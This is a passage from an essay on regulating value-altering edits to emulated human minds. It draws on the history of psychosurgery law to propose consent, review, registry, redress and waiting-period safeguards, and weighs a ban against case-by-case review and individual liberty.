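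Ines could agree to the test before she is copied, knowing that she might wake up as the copy the engineers edit. That agreement should not bind the copy. The Nuremberg Code, which the Detroit judges used, lets a subject end an experiment if continuing seems impossible to her, and the copy should have at least that right. No one should delete the copy when the test is over, so she would also need guaranteed hosting.

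Tests would have to put many copies at risk to rule out rare harms. If 300 copies show no serious harm, the true risk could still be about 1%, and with 30 copies it could be nearly 10%. These figures assume that each copy is an independent trial. Copies that start from the same state and meet the same events may all react the same way, so engineers might learn little more from 300 of them than from one. The copies would have to live through different situations, and the results would still apply only to people much like Ines. Regulators should start with simulations, which have no mind to harm if they merely imitate outputs, and approve tests on copies only for edits that someone has a good medical reason to want.

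### Reviewers and the right to refuse

Emulated people would need four protections that came out of the debate over psychosurgery. The Detroit committees showed that the person proposing a change should not choose who reviews it. The Commission also wanted reviews held outside any institution that confined the patient, and guardians with no ties to that institution. M. Hunter Brown, a surgeon who thought the rules were keeping confined patients from useful operations, suggested a neutral ombudsman to settle questions of consent.

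They would also need protection from an operator who controls the interview. The company could run hundreds of copies of Ines through mock hearings to find the explanation that produced the most convincing consent, then use it on her. It could also pause her whenever she hesitated. Reviewers should take custody of a saved state of Ines, talk to her on their own computer and give her a lawyer there. The company should have to disclose every copy it has run, and lying about this should be a crime.

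Independent reviewers can still judge badly. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”* discusses Kevin Tobia's finding that people's judgments of whether someone is still the same person depend partly on whether the change seems good. They may think someone is still the same person after a large improvement but not after a smaller decline. Reviewers who meet a cheerful, helpful Ines after the edit might therefore decide that nothing important about her has changed. They could reduce this bias by writing down what she cares about before they learn which change the company wants.

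The Commission wanted every adult patient to have a veto, and that veto can apply almost unchanged to value-altering edits. Ines should be able to refuse the edit, with or without a good reason, until the moment it begins.

The new danger is that an edit could remove a person's wish to refuse further edits. Without ever proposing the change it wants, a company could start with a small edit that makes the person less anxious about being edited, then offer another that makes them more trusting, and they would sincerely agree to each. Reviewers should therefore measure the total change since the person last decided freely, and apply the strictest review to any edit that weakens their ability to object.

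A dangerous emulation might use the veto to block an edit that would make it less dangerous. Gold's conditions for surgery without consent apply here, especially that no alternative should protect the person's rights better. Operators can usually pause an emulation or cut its connections to the outside world. Either would severely restrict its freedom but leave its values unchanged.

### Records, redress and moving abroad

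A compulsory register like the one the Commission proposed would be just as useful for edits. Texas already requires regular reports that include the patient's age, sex and race, who paid for the treatment, and autopsy findings if the patient dies within 14 days. Knowing who paid would be especially useful for edits.

But reporting edits afterwards is not enough when the operator can delete the patient. Suppose a company edits 100 copies, deletes the 60 that turn out badly and reports the rest. Its record would show 40 successes out of 40. The register must therefore list each person before the edit, along with every copy made for testing, and the operator must later account for all of them. Outsiders should see totals but not names, because a list of people's altered values would help anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

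For redress, Norway's flat payment is the best model, because proving harm would be even harder for someone whose edit had removed her sense of loss. But Norway waited for survivors to apply. An edited person might not see anything to complain about, so an independent advocate should be able to claim on her behalf, using the values she recorded beforehand. The operator should pay into the fund before making the edit, and the money must go somewhere the operator does not control. If the operator copied her after an unlawful edit, each copy would have a claim.

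Companies could evade all of these rules by moving. New South Wales could not stop a few patients from going to Melbourne for surgery, but they had to travel, and the surgeons needed a hospital. A company could send a saved copy of Ines to a computer in another country in minutes, edit her there and bring her back. Chandler and colleagues recommend that governments harmonize their standards for psychiatric neurosurgery, and harmonization would matter far more for emulations. Until it happened, a country could make it an offence to export a person's saved state without permission, or to employ anyone who had been edited without authorization in any country. Inspectors could enforce this against large employers at home, but a customer who bought advertising copy from abroad could not tell who had written it.

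### Edits that produce their own approval

After the edit, Ines writes to the bereaved without distress and says she is glad the company helped her. She would say this whether the edit had freed her from a needless scruple or destroyed a sound conviction. An engineer could add the gladness on purpose. If she is certain to approve either way, her approval is no evidence of which happened. Lobotomy patients' contentment was weak evidence for the same reason, though their surgeons could not produce it by design.

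One response is that hers is the only opinion that counts now. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, discusses people with dementia who no longer grasp what used to matter to them, and observes that people do not ordinarily consult someone's former values to decide what is good for her. If a woman gives up a religion, her friends do not keep serving the interests of the believer she used to be.

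It is also hard to find a neutral standpoint from which to overrule her. Paul (2020), in *Whose Preferences?*, describes Mrs Black, who does not want life-prolonging treatment if she can no longer recognize her family. Once dementia has brought her to that point, she is content and wants to live. Paul argues that no higher-order preference can settle the conflict, because there is "no temporally neutral fact" about what she prefers, only what she wanted before and what she wants afterwards.

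If Paul is right, nobody can defend the old Ines by calling her the true one. But whichever self is real, nobody chose the preferences that disease left Mrs Black with, whereas the company chose Ines's new preferences and profits from them. The company should not be able to cite an approval it manufactured as permission, just as a forger cannot rely on a signature he wrote himself. This is a reason to discount Ines's approval when the company offers it as a defence, but not to treat her as if she no longer mattered.

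**Consent given beforehand** avoids the problem because the edit has not yet changed the mind that decides. It works only if Ines is secure when she gives it. Even then, Paul's argument limits it, because a person cannot know before such a change what it will be like to have undergone it. Reports from people who have had the edit would help only partly, since those reports may also be products of the edit.

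Prior consent should also expire. Connecticut treats written consent to psychosurgery as valid for 30 days and lets the patient revoke it at any time. Consent to an edit should also lapse as soon as any other edit takes effect. Otherwise, someone's early consent could be used to authorize a long series of changes. When Ines consents, she should record which changes she would count as losses.

**Judgment by an unedited copy**, which Bostrom and Shulman propose, has limits even if nobody threatens the copy. The copy can observe only what the edited Ines says and does, so she does not know what the change is like from the inside. She also shares whatever fears or adapted preferences Ines had when the company saved the copy, so her approval would not show that those preferences had formed freely.

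The company could abuse this remedy by asking one copy after another until one approves. If each copy had a 20% chance of approving after seeing different evidence, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one of ten would approve. Reviewers should fix the number of copies in advance and hear from all of them, running them on a computer the company does not control. An objection should stop the edit from becoming permanent. Approval should count in favour of the edit but should not be decisive.

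**A waiting period** makes a hasty decision less likely. California's 72-hour wait gives a patient time to talk to her family and change her mind. But the company controls how fast Ines runs. At a thousandth of normal speed, she would experience 72 hours as just over four minutes. At a thousand times normal speed, she would experience them as more than eight years, perhaps alone. Gizmodo raises the related question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. The law should set a minimum wait in both calendar time and the time she experiences, and guarantee her free contact with people outside the company throughout. A wait doesn't help against pressure that never lets up, and a wait after the edit does little if her new contentment is permanent.

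**Restoration from a saved state** seems to solve irreversibility, which worried nearly every psychosurgery reviewer, but it would erase everything Ines had experienced since the state was saved. After a week this might be acceptable. After five years the edited Ines may have a marriage and friends, and replacing her with the earlier version would come close to killing her. Running both would create two people with a claim to one life. If the edited Ines refused to be restored, the veto meant to protect her from the company would keep the company's edit in place. An independent body would also have to keep the saved state, or the company could erase it or secretly run it.

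The solution is to make restoration the default while the change is still recent. Ines would consent only to a short trial, after which the edit would end automatically. She would then decide in her earlier state whether to have the edit again, with secure hosting and a full record of the trial. This would give her something like the on-and-off comparison that deep brain stimulation allows, though engineers might not be able to reverse the edit without also erasing her memories of the trial. If they could not, she would have to rely on the record.

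On the last day of the trial, the edited Ines might beg to stay as she was. This is the best objection to the scheme, since somebody would have to overrule a person who seemed to know what she wanted. Her earlier consent justifies overruling her only because the trial is brief and she agreed to nothing more. A year-long trial would be much harder to defend. If the restored Ines, under no threat, then asked for a permanent edit, her consent would be about as good as any patient's, though she would probably want to know what she would gain from it.

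### Ban it, review it or leave it to the individual

The case for prohibition is stronger for edits than it was for surgery. An Oregon or English panel that wrongly approved an operation harmed one patient, but a wrongly approved edit could leave a million workers starting life with the damage if the company may copy the result. An operator can also rehearse the hearing, hide its failures and produce a satisfied patient, so review might falsely reassure the public. The law also already limits consent, since the Detroit judges noted that a person cannot validly consent to his own murder or maiming.

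But a total ban, meant to protect Ines, would also deny treatment to an emulated person who inherited a crippling obsession from her original and wants to be rid of it. She would be left to suffer, perhaps for centuries. The ban might even stop engineers from repairing a copying error that had made her cruel. A narrower ban would meet most of this objection. It could forbid edits that mainly benefit the operator, or that anyone with power over the person has asked for, and still allow treatment.

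Supporters of case-by-case authorization can argue that only a hearing can distinguish these two women's cases. Both signed the same form, and a lawyer with access to the company's records could find out why each did. The Commission rejected a flat ban on psychosurgery for confined patients for this reason, and critics of *Kaimowitz* argued that courts should not conclusively presume that a whole class of people cannot consent.

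The main difficulty for this position is the number of requests. If a million emulated people each requested one edit a year, they would need about 77 tribunals as busy as Victoria's was in 2024–25. Emulated reviewers could do the work, but whoever ran them could edit them to be agreeable. Regulators could instead approve well-tested treatments as a class and reserve hearings for new edits and dependent people. That would help only if the classes were narrow, since "anxiety reduction" could cover edits to both a phobia and Ines's conscience.

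Defenders of individual liberty point out that a competent person may already change her values through study, prayer or therapy without anyone's permission. Some critics of *Kaimowitz* held that the Constitution could no more forbid consent to psychosurgery than consent to psychotherapy. The California Court of Appeal accepted that keeping a willing patient from treatment can restrict her freedom of thought. Koivuniemi and Otto suggest that stimulation which stops a tremor could be called "mind freedom", because it lets the patient act on her own choices. An edit that ended an addiction might deserve the same name. On this view, the New South Wales ban sensibly applies only to "another person", which leaves people free to change themselves.

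This argument is convincing for someone who owns her computer and is under no pressure, but it must answer the objection that Ines could run the company's edit herself. Freedom to edit oneself would also affect people who chose not to do it. If some workers removed their need for rest or their dislike of unpleasant tasks, employers could prefer them, and everyone else might have to do the same to pay for hosting. Guaranteed hosting would reduce that pressure but not end it, because people want more than to be kept running. A person with secure hosting should therefore be free to make reversible changes to herself, while a permanent edit, or one that removes her wish to undo it, should still require a trial and an outside review.
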